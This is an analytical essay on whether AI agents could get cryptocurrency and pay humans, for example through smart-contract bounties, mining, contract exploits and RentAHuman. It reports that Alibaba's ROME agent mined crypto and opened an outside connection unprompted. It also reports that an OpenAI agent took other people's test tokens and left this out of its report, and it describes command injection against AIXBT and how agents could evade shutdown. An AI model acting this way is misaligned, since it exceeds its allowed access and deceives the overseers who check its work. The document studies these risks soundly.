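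The difficulty with identity checks is still informative, because it is the one obstacle a permissionless seller of computing removes. If an agent fails to copy itself only because cloud companies check its identity, a host that accepts tokens without such checks could let it succeed. The payment method matters less if the agent also fails at other steps.

"Unstoppable" also overstates what such a host provides. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes experimental agents, on a system called Spore.fun, that no human can reach in and stop. A sealed chip can prevent anyone from altering an agent or reading its key while it runs, but the machine's owner can still unplug it. To survive that, the agent needs copies on machines with different owners, and a human who wants to stop it must find them all. Allen and colleagues themselves treat detecting and shutting down such agents as an open research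 question.

An AI could also lose its operator without escaping. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* notes that people put agents on blockchains to earn money, with the owner holding the owner's keys and collecting the surplus. If the owner dies and leaves the keys to nobody, the agent may go on trading and paying its bills unsupervised.

### Money and contracts that outlast the AI

When an AI is shut down, its tokens stay on the ledger. Anyone who still has the key, such as an accomplice, an operator or another copy of the AI, can spend them. If the only key is lost in the shutdown, nobody can spend them and the purchasing power is gone. An operator who shuts down an agent should therefore want to know where its keys are as well as whether the process has stopped.

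A smart contract is different because it can release money without the AI's key. Juels, Kosba and Shi describe how a criminal can "set up a contract and walk away", and Marino and Juels apply this to an AI that posts a bounty before being shut down. The contract stays inactive on the blockchain until somebody sends it a transaction, which the person claiming the reward can do for a small network fee. Because the contract has no server to pay for, it can hold $450 for years, while an agent with a $15 daily bill would spend that amount in a month.

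However, the contract that survives is only a fixed offer. It cannot look for new people, answer questions, raise the price or change the task. It can spend only the money it already holds, so $450 buys at most 18 photographs at $25 each. It could still do harm if one dangerous act is enough, but it is poorly suited to a plan in which each job depends on the result of the previous one. A contract triggered by news of an event also depends on the service that reports it, which may close, change its format or start charging a fee.

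Juels and colleagues suggest designing blockchains so that an authority, or a large enough group of participants, can remove a criminal contract. They think this would be easier to introduce than registering every user, but they leave open whether cryptocurrency users would accept it and whom those users would trust with the power. Marino and Juels propose kill switches and wallets that need both a human's signature and the agent's. A developer can build such controls into an agent's tools, but an agent that writes its own contract could leave them out.

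### Why guaranteed payment might attract people

Automatic payment is the part of the argument that most directly concerns hired people. Juels and colleagues begin with the problem that criminals distrust each other and cannot turn to a court. Reputation systems and middlemen exist, but police infiltrate them, and the FBI turned out to be running one well-known criminal marketplace. A contract that automatically releases the payment on delivery removes the need for a middleman. It also reduces contact between the two sides, leaving police fewer messages to intercept.

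They say such a contract must be "commission-fair", meaning that either the crime happens and the perpetrator receives the agreed payment, or neither happens. This requires more than a fair swap. In one of their examples, the contract buys a stolen digital credential. The victim could cancel the credential, then hand it over and claim the reward. The swap would be fair because the credential is real, but the client would have paid for something worthless. They solve this by letting the client withdraw if the victim cancels, and they have to define fairness separately for each kind of crime.

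The guarantee can determine whether someone accepts a lawful odd job. Suppose taking the photograph costs the photographer $15 in time and trouble, and the anonymous client offers $25. The photographer should accept only if the chance of payment is above 60%. If the photographer estimates the chance at about 50%, the average payment is $12.50, and the photographer declines. A contract that raises the chance to 90% raises the average payment to $22.50, and the photographer accepts.

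But the client could reach the same result by offering $31, which is worth $15.50 at even odds. It could also pay half in advance, giving the photographer $12.50 for certain and an even chance of the rest, worth $18.75 in total. The advance puts the client's money at risk, but for a small job that may be cheaper than writing a contract. A client that pays repeatedly can also build a reputation for paying. The guarantee should therefore matter most for expensive jobs between parties who will never deal with each other again, which are also the jobs where people have most reason to be careful about a contract written by a stranger.

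Worry about payment is only part of what deters people from serious crimes. A contract does not remove their moral objections, and it reduces their fear of prison only to the extent that it reduces contact with the client. How many people would accept a harmful job from a contract but refuse it from an anonymous client depends on human behaviour and cannot be inferred from the contract's design.

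Marino and Juels add that many suppliers would not be criminals. Someone who sells computing power through a smart contract might never learn that the buyer is an AI, and might not care, because the payment is certain. Such a seller need not be willing to help with anything harmful. Guaranteed payment would help an AI more in buying ordinary services than in hiring accomplices, although a harmful plan could depend on ordinary services.

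### Who tells the contract what happened

All of this depends on the contract being able to verify that the job is done. This is sometimes possible for digital goods. For example, a program can check mathematically that an encrypted file contains the requested key without decrypting the file. No calculation can show that a fence was painted or a parcel delivered, so the contract needs an oracle, an outside source that reports whether the work was done.

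Juels and colleagues rely on authenticated data feeds, which are reports that a known source has digitally signed. The contract checks the signature and pays if the report describes the event. It must also verify that the claimant was responsible for the event, and they sketch a cryptographic method for doing so. They formally define fairness for physical crimes but do not prove that their design achieves it, because a proof would require a mathematical model of the physical world. In 2016 they expected such contracts to become possible once enough data feeds existed.

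A signed report can still be false. If a contract pays for a photograph of a blue fence, the photographer can paint a fence blue or generate the image with AI. When faking the work is easier than doing it, the money goes to people who fake it. The contract pays out exactly as its code specifies, but the buyer gets a false report, and honest workers may finish the job only to find that someone else has already taken the reward.

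Language models make one part of this easier, because they can read a news article and decide whether it describes the right event. Older smart contracts could not interpret news reports, which have no standard format. Allen and colleagues think this ability could make contracts that pay for crimes more practical. They list three ways to deal with the model's mistakes: accept them, let humans settle disputes, or have the model decline to decide when it is unsure. Human arbitration is slower, and it brings back the people the contract was supposed to replace.

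Those people can also refuse. Allen and colleagues suggest that a company that runs an oracle could screen requests for signs of a crime. The company would need to see the contract's code to know what the answer is for, because a question about whether a news story mentions a blue fence looks harmless by itself. They acknowledge that screening will sometimes fail and that someone might set up a rogue oracle that does none. But potential claimants would have to trust that oracle with their payment, and it is hard to see why they would trust an anonymous reporter more than an anonymous client.

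A contract that relies on public reports also gives the weakest guarantee of payment for hidden work, which a secretive AI would need most. News coverage can confirm an event that is conspicuous enough for journalists to report, but such an event will usually interest the police too. No public report would show that somebody quietly mixed the contents of two vials in a kitchen, as in Yudkowsky's scenario. A courier's tracking page might confirm that a parcel arrived, but not what was in it. For hidden work the AI would have to examine the evidence itself and decide whether to pay, so the hired person would again be relying on a stranger's word.

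Practical evidence that these contracts work for physical acts is thin. Juels and colleagues tested pieces of their designs, and their timings show that computing time is not an obstacle. According to *Bet and Attack* (2020), later researchers turned mostly to bribes for disrupting mining, the process by which computers add to some blockchains. Ten years after the first paper, Allen and colleagues still discuss the idea under the heading "Future Risk". These sources are also not independent. Ari Juels co-wrote the 2016 paper and the position paper, co-edited the survey, and is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, whose business is oracles. His experience makes him well placed to explain how such a contract would work, but the three papers with his name on them should not count as separate confirmations that it would work.

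### What is true by definition and what needs evidence

Parts of the argument follow from how blockchains work. Any person or program that can produce a valid signature can move the funds. A smart contract pays when its coded condition is met, and an AI that nobody can stop will keep spending while it has money. These statements are not evidence of how often such situations occur. The last is especially easy to misread, because having a name for unstoppable agents does not show that anyone could build one.

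Assessing the claim that an AI would have money of its own requires evidence from actual systems on how many agents have a key that no human can use, how many could earn more than they cost to run, and whether they could move to a new host before their operators noticed. In the formula for added risk, these facts help determine c, the chance that the crypto route lets the AI pay. Automaticity affects q, the chance that everything else succeeds. An experiment could test part of this effect by offering people the same lawful job with and without a guaranteed payment.

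The remaining premise is that the harms do not arise with ordinary currency. For this to hold, Marino and Juels would need s, the chance that some other route works, to be close to zero. The premise is false as stated for an AI that can use its operator's card, since a card can also pay for a harmful errand, even if the bank has a better chance of stopping it. For an AI without an operator, the premise might be nearly true, but only if the other routes usually fail.

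## Whether an AI could get money to spend

A payment rail moves money but does not supply it. The formula for added risk used the same 50% chance that an AI has funds, with or without permissionless rails. If cryptocurrency also makes money easier to get, that chance should be higher in the world that has the rails. Suppose it rises to 60%, and the AI can spend the extra money only in tokens. With c at 0.6 and s at 0.9, the total chance of harm then rises from 0.96% to 1.08%, which is 20% higher than in a world without the rails, rather than 7% higher. When substitutes are good, a modest effect on funding can therefore add more risk than the whole effect on payment.

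An AI may need only small sums. A photograph costs $25, and an agent that pays $15 a day for its own servers needs $450 a month. An AI that misuses its operator's accounts can often get that much already, so a new source of money matters most to an AI that has no operator or whose operator checks the bank statements.

An AI can hire people only with real money that it can spend without its operator's agreement. Reported earnings for AI systems can overstate how much of this money they have. The earnings may exist only in a simulation, or the figure may leave out what the AI cost to run. Sometimes the money is real but a person holds the key to the wallet.

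### Gifts and donations

Truth Terminal is the best-known AI with a fortune. According to Marino and Juels, it was given a wallet containing GOAT, a meme token (one with no business behind it, whose price depends on attention), and promoted the token until the holding was worth more than $1 million. People supplied the wallet and made the purchases that raised the price. Marino and Juels do not say whether Truth Terminal could make a payment that its human keeper had not approved. If only the keeper had the key, the keeper had gained a million dollars on paper and the AI had nothing it could spend itself. The episode is good evidence that people will buy a token an AI promotes, but weak evidence that an AI has had a million dollars to spend.

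Crypto donations are easier to receive, because anyone can send tokens to a published address, while an ordinary fundraising site usually requires a named organiser with a bank account. But fewer people can readily donate this way, since most people have a bank account and no tokens. An AI that can use an ordinary account would probably raise more by asking for ordinary money. An AI without an operator may be able to raise money only from people who have tokens.

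An AI could also be given money by mistake. If Lobstar Wilde's accidental $450,000 tip had gone to another agent, that agent would have had the money without persuading anyone to give it.

### Earnings

AI agents can do work that people pay for, such as writing code, and x402 lets them charge for it without a bank account. *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey since updated with figures to 1 September 2026, counted 432,913 payments through one x402 contract on the Base blockchain. The payments began in November 2025 and totalled $130,171. About $104,000 moved on one day in December, when many addresses passed on nearly everything they received, so the same dollars were counted several times. The median payment was about a tenth of a cent. In March 2026, the busiest month, 240,098 payments added up to $326. In August there were only 1,098 payments, averaging less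 than a cent each, so sellers received less than $11 in total.

The best month apart from December was May 2026, at $18,500. There were at most 47 sellers that month, so the average seller took in at least about $390 before costs, not far below the $450 that the example agent needs. But one large seller could have earned most of the money while dozens made almost nothing, and the ledger does not show which sellers were AI systems and which were companies with websites. The count also misses payments on other blockchains and some on Base, so the true total is higher. It would also miss any jobs that somebody pays for directly in tokens. Even so, an AI that relied on the recorded market for its income would usually have run out of money.

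Crypto makes it possible for an AI without an operator to receive payment. An ordinary freelance marketplace would probably want to verify the AI's identity, and models struggled with identity checks in the 2025 tests of self-copying. Most customers use ordinary marketplaces, though, and Allen and colleagues acknowledge that crypto is not widely used for payments. An AI that can use its operator's accounts can sell to those customers, but the operator can then see the income.

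### Issuing tokens and trading them

An agent can also create a token and offer it for sale worldwide within minutes. Ordinary finance has no real equivalent, because a company selling shares to the public needs lawyers and has to satisfy a regulator. Marino and Juels mention ElizaOS, a toolkit for building crypto agents, which includes a "Token Launcher" agent that issues meme tokens, manages the market in them and runs publicity campaigns.

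Few of these tokens find many buyers. Shen and colleagues found 979 tokens connected with AI agents on 1 September 2026, with a combined value of $16 billion. The ten largest made up 57.8% of that value, and the median token was worth $234,397. The median had been $5.2 million in April 2025, although the later count covers a wider range of tokens. It is fairer to look only at the 275 tokens from April 2025, which lost 36.4% of their combined value in seventeen months. Of these, 80 stopped trading. Shen and colleagues describe entry to this market as cheap, abundant and "almost entirely uncompensated".

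Even these values overstate the money available, because they multiply the latest price by the number of tokens. If an agent issues a billion tokens and sells a thousand of them for a total of one dollar, its tokens are valued at $1 million, but it has only one dollar in its wallet and may not find buyers for many more at that price. People also run the projects behind most of the large tokens, so the value of those tokens is weak evidence of how much agents own.

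To profit from trading existing tokens, an AI needs starting money and better judgement than other traders. If each trade costs 0.3%, an agent without that advantage that trades its whole $450 once a day loses about $1.35 a day on average, in addition to its running costs. Crypto lets an AI trade without a brokerage account, at any hour and with tiny amounts. This makes it easier to start trading but gives the AI no reason to expect a profit.

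### Mining on somebody else's computers

Mining turns computing power into tokens without a customer. The network pays the address submitted with the work and doesn't check whose computer did it. Without crypto, an AI that took over a company's servers would have to find somebody willing to buy the computing time, so here crypto creates a source of money that would not otherwise exist.

At least one AI system has started mining cryptocurrency without instruction. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by Alibaba researchers, describes how they trained a coding agent called ROME. During training, a firewall flagged attempts to reach the internal network from the training servers, along with traffic that looked like mining. The researchers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the violations recurred across several training runs, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with the agent's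 logs. The traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the steps that caused it. The agent had not been told to mine, and its tasks did not require it. It had also opened a remote-access connection from an Alibaba machine to an outside address. Marino and Juels write that the agent opened such connections in order to mine, but *Let It Flow* reports the connection and the mining as separate observations.

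The researchers call these events "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. That would fit the worry that an AI gathers resources because they help with almost any goal. But a model that has read a great deal of code has also read mining scripts, and might run one without having any use for the money. The researchers do not say how much was mined or whose address would have received it, and they give no sign that the agent spent anything.

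Mining is also a wasteful way to raise money. Suppose a chip that rents for $2 an hour earns $0.50 a day in tokens. A hundred of them running for a week would produce $350 and cost their owner $33,600 in lost use. The AI doesn't bear that cost, but the owner is likely to notice it. In Alibaba's case, a firewall raised the alarm first. An AI without an operator would lose money mining on rented chips, so it would have to break into somebody's machines to profit.

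### Theft from smart contracts

A flaw in a smart contract's code can let a stranger take everything the contract holds, in a transaction that no bank reviews. Smart contracts routinely secure more than $100 billion in assets, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). A thief who breaks into a company's ordinary computers more often gets data, and then needs a buyer and an account to receive the payment.

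Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a research programme with Anthropic, measured this ability in dollars. They collected 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. An agent got an hour to work, a million units of the network's currency and a private copy of the blockchain from around the time of the attack, so no real money moved. It succeeded if it ended with at least a tenth of a unit more than it started with. To make sure models were not just remembering published attacks, the researchers separately reported results for attacks that happened after the models' training data ended.

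The researchers then ran a test closer to stealing for income. From 9.4 million recent contracts, they picked 2,849 that were in active use, held at least $1,000 and had no known flaw. They then had two models search copies of these contracts for flaws.

Several groups ran further tests in 2026. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated the Anthropic test with twelve attacks from 2026. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used 200 past attacks and told the agent what kind of flaw to look for and which function it was in. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gave agents no hints and used only attacks more recent than any of the models.

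| Test | What the agents faced | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, past attacks | 34 contracts with a flaw that the agent had to find | $4.6 million from 19 contracts, using the best result of three models |
| Xiao and colleagues, search | 2,849 contracts with no known flaw | $3,694 from two contracts |
| Cheng and colleagues | 12 contracts with a flaw, eight tries at each | $35 million from all 12, by Claude Mythos Preview |
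| Huang and colleagues | 200 cases, with the type and location of the flaw given | $57.4 million, by GPT-5.5 |
| Peng and colleagues | 22 new attacks, no hints, five agents | Nothing |

The millions all come from contracts that somebody had already robbed, so they were known to be worth robbing. Running GPT-5.5 cost Huang and colleagues $2.39 a case, or $478 for all 200, and each dollar of computing brought in about $120,000. In the search by Xiao and colleagues, running GPT-5 cost $3,476, nearly all of it spent on finding a contract to rob. Each dollar brought in $1.06, for a profit of $218, which would have paid for eight photographs.

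That profit assumes that the thief pays for the search. If an AI runs on its operator's account, the operator pays and the AI keeps all $3,694, enough for 147 photographs. An AI without an operator must spend $3,476 before it gets anything back. Such an AI needs the money most and is least able to pay for the search, though this should matter less as models become cheaper and better at choosing where to look.

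The best of the five agents tested by Peng and colleagues detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the five made a profit from any of them. OpenAI's EVMbench had reported a 72.2% success rate on a selected set of older flaws. Different test conditions probably explain much of the gap. Agents in the new test had to prepare the tokens for the attack themselves, while Xiao and colleagues gave theirs a million units of currency. The models Peng and colleagues tested also date from February 2026 or earlier. Mythos Preview later succeeded on twelve out of twelve, with eight tries each, so the zero does not establish a limit on current systems.

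Cheng and colleagues also report that the total their models can steal has doubled every 0.7 months since Claude Opus 4.5. This measure is fragile because a model can double its total by breaking into one more rich contract, without being twice as good at theft. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the money in the earlier test, and Xiao and colleagues found that the amount taken depended mainly on how much a contract held.

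A real thief would also face competition, which the simulations leave out. An anonymous rescuer emptied the first of the two flawed contracts found in the search and returned the assets to their owners. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the second, a real attacker drained about $1,000 from it. Money in a contract with an easy flaw does not stay there long, and as more people use AI to look for such flaws, each searcher should find less.

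Even with these deductions, theft is where crypto adds most to an AI's chance of getting funds. In 2025, agents found real flaws worth between one thousand and a few thousand dollars, and one such theft would fund an AI for months at $15 a day. Without permissionless rails, there would still be stolen cards and hacked bank accounts, but far fewer programs that release money to anyone who exploits a mistake in them.

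### Taking funds without instruction

Researchers told the agents in these tests to steal, but on 26 June 2026 an OpenAI model took funds during training without being told to. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, the agent had to put contracts on Sepolia, a practice version of Ethereum whose tokens have no value, and needed some of those tokens for the network fee. OpenAI had not given it a funded wallet or permission to use anyone else's. The agent checked 362 addresses whose keys anyone could work out from public information, found one with enough tokens, spent them and left this out of its final report.

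Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes the agent's reasoning about whether using the funds was ethical. The agent decided that they were "effectively abandoned" and without value. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days after it happened, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*.

Unlike the simulated thefts, this one took place on a live network and involved somebody else's wallet. But the tokens were worthless, and the agent used that as part of its justification, so it might have left real money alone. The incident is better evidence that the need for money can come before the search for it. The agent was not trying to get rich, but its task required a fee, and it went looking for funds when it could not pay. An AI that needed to pay a photographer would be in much the same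 position. The three-month delay also matters, because that is ample time to spend a few hundred dollars.

### Keeping the money

An AI that has money can lose it. AIXBT, an agent widely followed for its comments on crypto markets, lost 55.5 ether, worth about $100,000, to an attacker. Marino and Juels attribute the loss to command injection, in which an attacker gives the agent text that it treats as an instruction. AIXBT seemed to confirm this when it posted that it "got baited" into sending the money. Protos' *‘AI’ crypto trading agent, aixbt, hacked for $100K* reports a different explanation from a person affiliated with the project, who said that nobody had tricked the agent and that the attacker had got into a dashboard and queued two replies that led to the payment. AIXBT then stopped giving its own explanation and talked about better security after a server move. It had also put the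 loss at 30 ether, so an agent's statements about its finances are weak evidence.

If the attacker used the dashboard, anyone with access to it could make AIXBT pay, so the agent never had sole control of its funds. If the attacker tricked the agent, a stranger could take the money without the key, just by writing to it. An AI trying to hire people cannot avoid this danger by ignoring strangers, because it has to read their messages.

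AIXBT's team could investigate the break-in, move the servers and keep working, and it said the loss would not affect development. An AI without an operator would have to do all of that itself, and if the attacker had taken its last $450, it could not pay for the servers it runs on.

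## Whether people take paid work from an anonymous or artificial employer

An AI with $450 in its wallet still has to find someone willing to work for it. The closest thing to a direct test of whether people will is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents could hire people. Workers list their skills, location and hourly rate. An agent can search the profiles, post a job, hire an applicant and release payment through an API (an interface for other programs) or through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside services. People can also post jobs through an ordinary web page.

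Workers signed up quickly for RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the founders launched the site on 1 February, woke up to 130 applicants and had more than 145,000 within days. Agents were much slower to join. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* reported the site's own early figures of 164,457 people for hire and 81 agents posting jobs, or about 2,000 people for each agent.

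### The first 303 posts

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) made the first systematic study of the site in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*. On 20 February they downloaded all 303 publicly visible job posts, which dated from the site's first weeks. One post can hire hundreds of people, and together the posts offered 12,049 places. The median pay was $25 per worker, and more than a third of posts offered less than $10. Workers could do 91.7% of the jobs remotely.

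Each account's ID shows how its owner reached the site. Posters used the web page for 204 posts, an API key for 52 and MCP for 47. Mehta and Deshkumar call the 99 API and MCP posts (32.7%) programmatic.

That figure doesn't measure the share of jobs that AIs posted. A person can write a short script that posts jobs with an API key, or approve each step of an MCP session. An agent that operates a web browser, meanwhile, would look like a person using the web page. Mehta and Deshkumar therefore call 32.7% a lower bound on automated posting, which seems right, but it is neither a lower nor an upper bound on posting by autonomous AI.

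The job posts showed many signs of automation. About 42% of programmatic posts came within a minute of the previous one, compared with 17% of web posts. One MCP account, which used the names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor" at different times, posted 20 jobs with a median gap of 28 seconds. But a simple script also posts in bursts, so the timing doesn't show whether the posts came from a script or from an AI that decided it needed help.

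The individual posts are more informative. An agent named Clawdia posted a request for someone to bring an item to a man in Barcelona at exactly 19:30. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as a complete path from software to the physical world with no apparent human review. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026), a paper on criminal liability, quotes the post, which shows that the item was a cold Pepsi and the man was the agent's own user, "my human David", who presumably knew about the request.

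Another agent offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, explaining "I need a body", and got 31 applicants. An account named Cursor Agent, apparently working from inside a programmer's code editor, posted seven software and design jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar suggest that the programmer might not have known about the jobs, which would make this the closest case to an AI hiring people without permission, but they cannot rule out that the programmer asked for them.

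### The abusive jobs

The two researchers independently judged whether each post was relevant to security. They disagreed on 24 posts and settled them by discussion. They then sorted the abusive posts into six classes.

| Kind of abuse | Posts | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Open email and phone accounts in bulk |
| Standing in for someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Pose as another person in job interviews and daily meetings |
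| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phone a public library and report its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Follow an account, with places for 500 workers |
| Help with one-time passcodes | 1 | $60 | Assist in getting past a login check |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Join a crypto exchange through the poster's referral link |

Mehta and Deshkumar write that a buyer can get all six kinds for a median of $25, but $25 is the median for all 303 posts, and four of the six kinds are cheaper.

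The counts are less reliable than the prices. The classes add up to 35 posts, but the same paper reports 51 abusive posts in its test of screening rules and doesn't explain the difference. The largest class, reconnaissance, is mostly mild. Seven of its twelve posts concerned the library's telephone, another asked for a photograph of a glacier, and the coders also included the Pepsi post. A more alarming post asked workers to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person.

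The worst jobs are weak evidence that AIs hire people to do harm. Both the email-account post and the interview post that Mehta and Deshkumar excerpt came through the web page, so people probably wrote them. The posts are better evidence about whether workers will take such jobs.

The email-account post offered $15 and drew 87 applications from 841 views, a rate of about 10%, compared with about 5% across the whole site. A post related to the interview job drew 72 applicants and the passcode job drew 79, while the median post drew 29. Better pay and more openings explain some of the difference, but an obviously dubious request does not seem to have deterred many people. However, these were small frauds that a worker could commit at home with little fear of prison, so the numbers cannot be used to predict how many people would accept jobs involving violence or sabotage.

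### What workers know about the employer

Every post on the site has a field for the type of poster. In the February data, 300 of the 303 posts were marked "human", including all 99 programmatic ones, while two were marked "other" and one "founder". A worker therefore could not reliably tell whether a person, a script or an AI was hiring. Account names did not help, since a poster could change them at will.

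The labels have since become more varied but no more reliable. iProfesional's *La plataforma donde agentes de IA pueden contratar a personas*, from October 2026, reports an analysis of 779 offers by Iman YeckehZaare, a postdoctoral researcher at MIT. He found that 676 were labeled human, 72 were labeled AI and 31 had another label. Posters choose their own labels, and YeckehZaare warned that public data cannot confirm them. Alexander Liteplo, the site's founder, said that people who run or use agents usually write the posts.

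People can also mistake a human employer for an AI. In Budapest, the artist Peter Weiler paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours holding a sign that read, in Hungarian and English, "An AI hired me for this job".

The February figures cannot show whether people avoid AI employers, because workers could not see who was hiring. Viewers applied to programmatic posts slightly less often than to web posts (4.8% against 5.5%), but they were reacting to the job description and the pay. A proper test would involve showing the same job to two groups of workers and telling only one group that the employer was an AI.

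Workers also seem willing to take jobs without knowing their purpose. iProfesional describes an offer of €9 to walk in circles outside the city hall in Porto for ten minutes and film it. The post gave no reason, and somebody did it. This would help an AI that wanted to hide its purpose, at least when the job looks harmless. A worker paid to phone a library about its opening hours, for example, has no reason to ask what the employer will do with the answer.

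Krook argues that this ignorance may leave nobody to convict. A hired person who does not know that a task serves a crime lacks criminal intent. Under the innocent agent principle, the guilt normally falls on whoever directed them, but an AI cannot have criminal intent either. Krook proposes strict liability, meaning liability without proof of intent, for hired people where the risk is common knowledge. That would give workers a reason to ask questions before taking an unusual job. But they can only ask the employer, who may lie, so strict liability would also punish some workers who had been deceived.

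### Many applicants and little finished work

Mehta and Deshkumar report 50,953 applications in their text but 29,953 in their breakdown by channel. Even the lower total is more than two applications for each place offered. Yet in the same breakdown, requesters filled only 0.8% of places.

Applications are a poor measure of willingness to do a job because they take almost no effort. If 29 people apply for one $25 job and the employer picks at random, each application is worth 86 cents on average, which may justify a minute of typing but not a trip across town. Gadget Review's *Rent-a-Human* mentions a $40 job to collect a parcel in San Francisco that had 30 applicants and was still not done after two days.

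The best-documented attempt to earn a living from agents failed completely. Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered himself at $20 an hour and then at $5, and heard from nobody. Wilkins's *Man Lets AI Rent His Body* reports that Rogers then began applying for jobs himself. He got no reply about a $10 job to listen to a podcast and tweet about it, but an agent accepted him almost at once to deliver flowers to the AI company Anthropic for $110. He backed out when he realised that the delivery was an advertisement for a start-up. The agent sent him ten messages in a day asking whether the flowers had arrived, then contacted him at his work email.

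Rogers's last job, putting up flyers, fell through after the collection point changed and the flyers were not ready, according to ITC.ua's *Журналіст два дні працював на ШІ з платформи RentAHuman*. He earned nothing in two days.

Rogers never completed a job, so his experience does not show that agents fail to pay. He gave up the flowers job because of its hidden purpose, which is a small piece of evidence that people sometimes care who they are working for. He did not complete the flyers job because it was badly organised. According to iProfesional, the newspaper El País interviewed four workers later in the year, and none had ever received a job from an AI.

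### Working first and hoping for the money

RentAHuman uses escrow, so the hirer's money should be in place before the worker starts. According to its home page, the hirer sets the task, chooses a person, reviews the proof and then approves the payment. The weakness of this arrangement is that the hirer decides whether the proof is good enough.

Some hirers get the work before hiring anyone. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent a screenshot with the application. The poster never accepted the application, so no payment was due. Mehta and Deshkumar think this trick is widespread, since 35 of the 37 posts marked completed had no places filled. But some posters might have lost interest and closed the job, or hired somebody through a messaging app. One test is not enough to show how common the trick is.

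Complaints about pay have also come from outside that test. Gustavo Pérez Tempranillo, who writes about AI, told El País that he was never paid for some jobs and was paid for others only after he insisted. His balance was three dollars.

In March 2026 an agent called Lobsty Klawfman offered $270 to anyone who would buy a lobster and release it into the sea. Wilkins reports in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human Feel Like a Groveling Publicity Stunt?* that the agent picked Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez from about 70 candidates. Alvarez rented a dinghy, released a lobster off Puerto Vallarta and posted the pictures. He then complained that he had worked for two days without pay. The agent announced that the money had left escrow, and its human handlers suggested that the site had failed to deliver it.

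People will evidently do small jobs for a stranger before they see any money, so an employer who does not intend to pay does not need a payment rail. An AI with no money could promise $25 to each of ten photographers, collect ten photographs and disappear without paying. This should work less well as jobs get more expensive or unpleasant, and less well again the second time, because people who feel cheated warn others. A reliable way to pay is therefore more valuable for keeping a workforce than for getting one job done.

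### Dollars or tokens

Of the 303 posts, 278 gave the price in dollars, 12 in euros and 13 (about 4%) in cryptocurrency, of which eight used ether, three USDC and two bitcoin. The listed currency does not show how workers were paid, since a site can price a job in dollars and pay in stablecoins.

RentAHuman apparently paid workers only in cryptocurrency at first. In the platform's first days, The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported that payment arrived in stablecoins. When Rogers joined, the site pushed him to connect a crypto wallet, and the option to link a bank account through Stripe, the payment company, kept producing errors. ITC.ua describes the wallet as the only payout method that worked.

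By September 2026, RentAHuman workers could withdraw their pay through Stripe, an ordinary payment service, according to Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains pour agir dans le monde réel*. Clubic also reports that the site adds an 18% fee to the worker's pay, so a $100 job costs the client $118. Under the site's terms, a client who sends an agent to hire people is responsible for what the agent does and must pay the workers. RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, and Clubic saw a counter above 800,000. Clubic notes that the counter does not show how many of those people have ever earned anything.

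This history suggests a modest role for cryptocurrency. It let a site that two people built in a day and a half pay workers abroad before its bank payouts worked. This helps people start such markets and might lead to more of them. Once a market exists, a payment company can handle the payments instead, and the agent hires the same people from the same list.

Older freelance sites don't require cryptocurrency. Krook notes that once a user has supplied a credit card or a login, an agent can hire people through Fiverr or Upwork, message them, fill in the forms and send the final payment. An AI that misuses its operator's accounts needs nothing more to hire people. The supply of willing people is part of q, the chance that everything except payment succeeds, and in this case q hardly depends on the payment rail.

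The answer could differ for an AI without an operator, which has nobody to be the responsible client. It might lie about having an operator, or use one of the rival services in Glama's directory of tools for AI agents. Glama's *Human Pages MCP Server* describes a service that accepts tokens, PayPal, Venmo and bank transfers, and lets agents exceed its daily limits by paying 25 cents per job offer over x402. A second listing is for a service that hires people in Russia for errands, address checks and photographs of shops, and prices everything in the stablecoin USDT.

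The Russian service is the clearest case where a permissionless rail might be hard to replace. Visa and Mastercard suspended their business in Russia in 2022, so a foreign agent's card would be of little use there, and s, the chance that some substitute works, is lower than it would be in San Francisco. However, both listings are sellers' advertisements, so they show that somebody offers the service but not whether an agent has ever hired anyone through it.

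### Strangers who hire people for crimes

People were paying strangers online for dishonest work long before AI agents could. A large market for petty online fraud operated openly before stablecoins existed. Mehta and Deshkumar cite two studies, from 2011 and 2012, which found that about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, an ordinary freelance site, involved abuse such as opening accounts in bulk or solving CAPTCHAs (the puzzles websites use to keep programs out). On RentAHuman the share was 12% or 17%, depending on which of the paper's counts is right. The definitions of abuse differ, so the gap between the sites means little.

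Another study they cite, from 2013, looked at underground merchants who sold fraudulent Twitter accounts. The merchants had registered 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam, and took in between $127,000 and $459,000 in ten months. Buyers and sellers in this market did not need to know each other either.

These markets involve online fraud. A closer comparison for physical harm is a handler who uses a messaging app to recruit a stranger to start a fire or damage a railway, and offers to pay in cryptocurrency. The messaging app contributes more to making this possible than the cryptocurrency does. The handler uses it to find the recruit, give instructions and receive a video as proof, all while staying anonymous. The cryptocurrency only adds a way to send money abroad without a bank asking what it is for.

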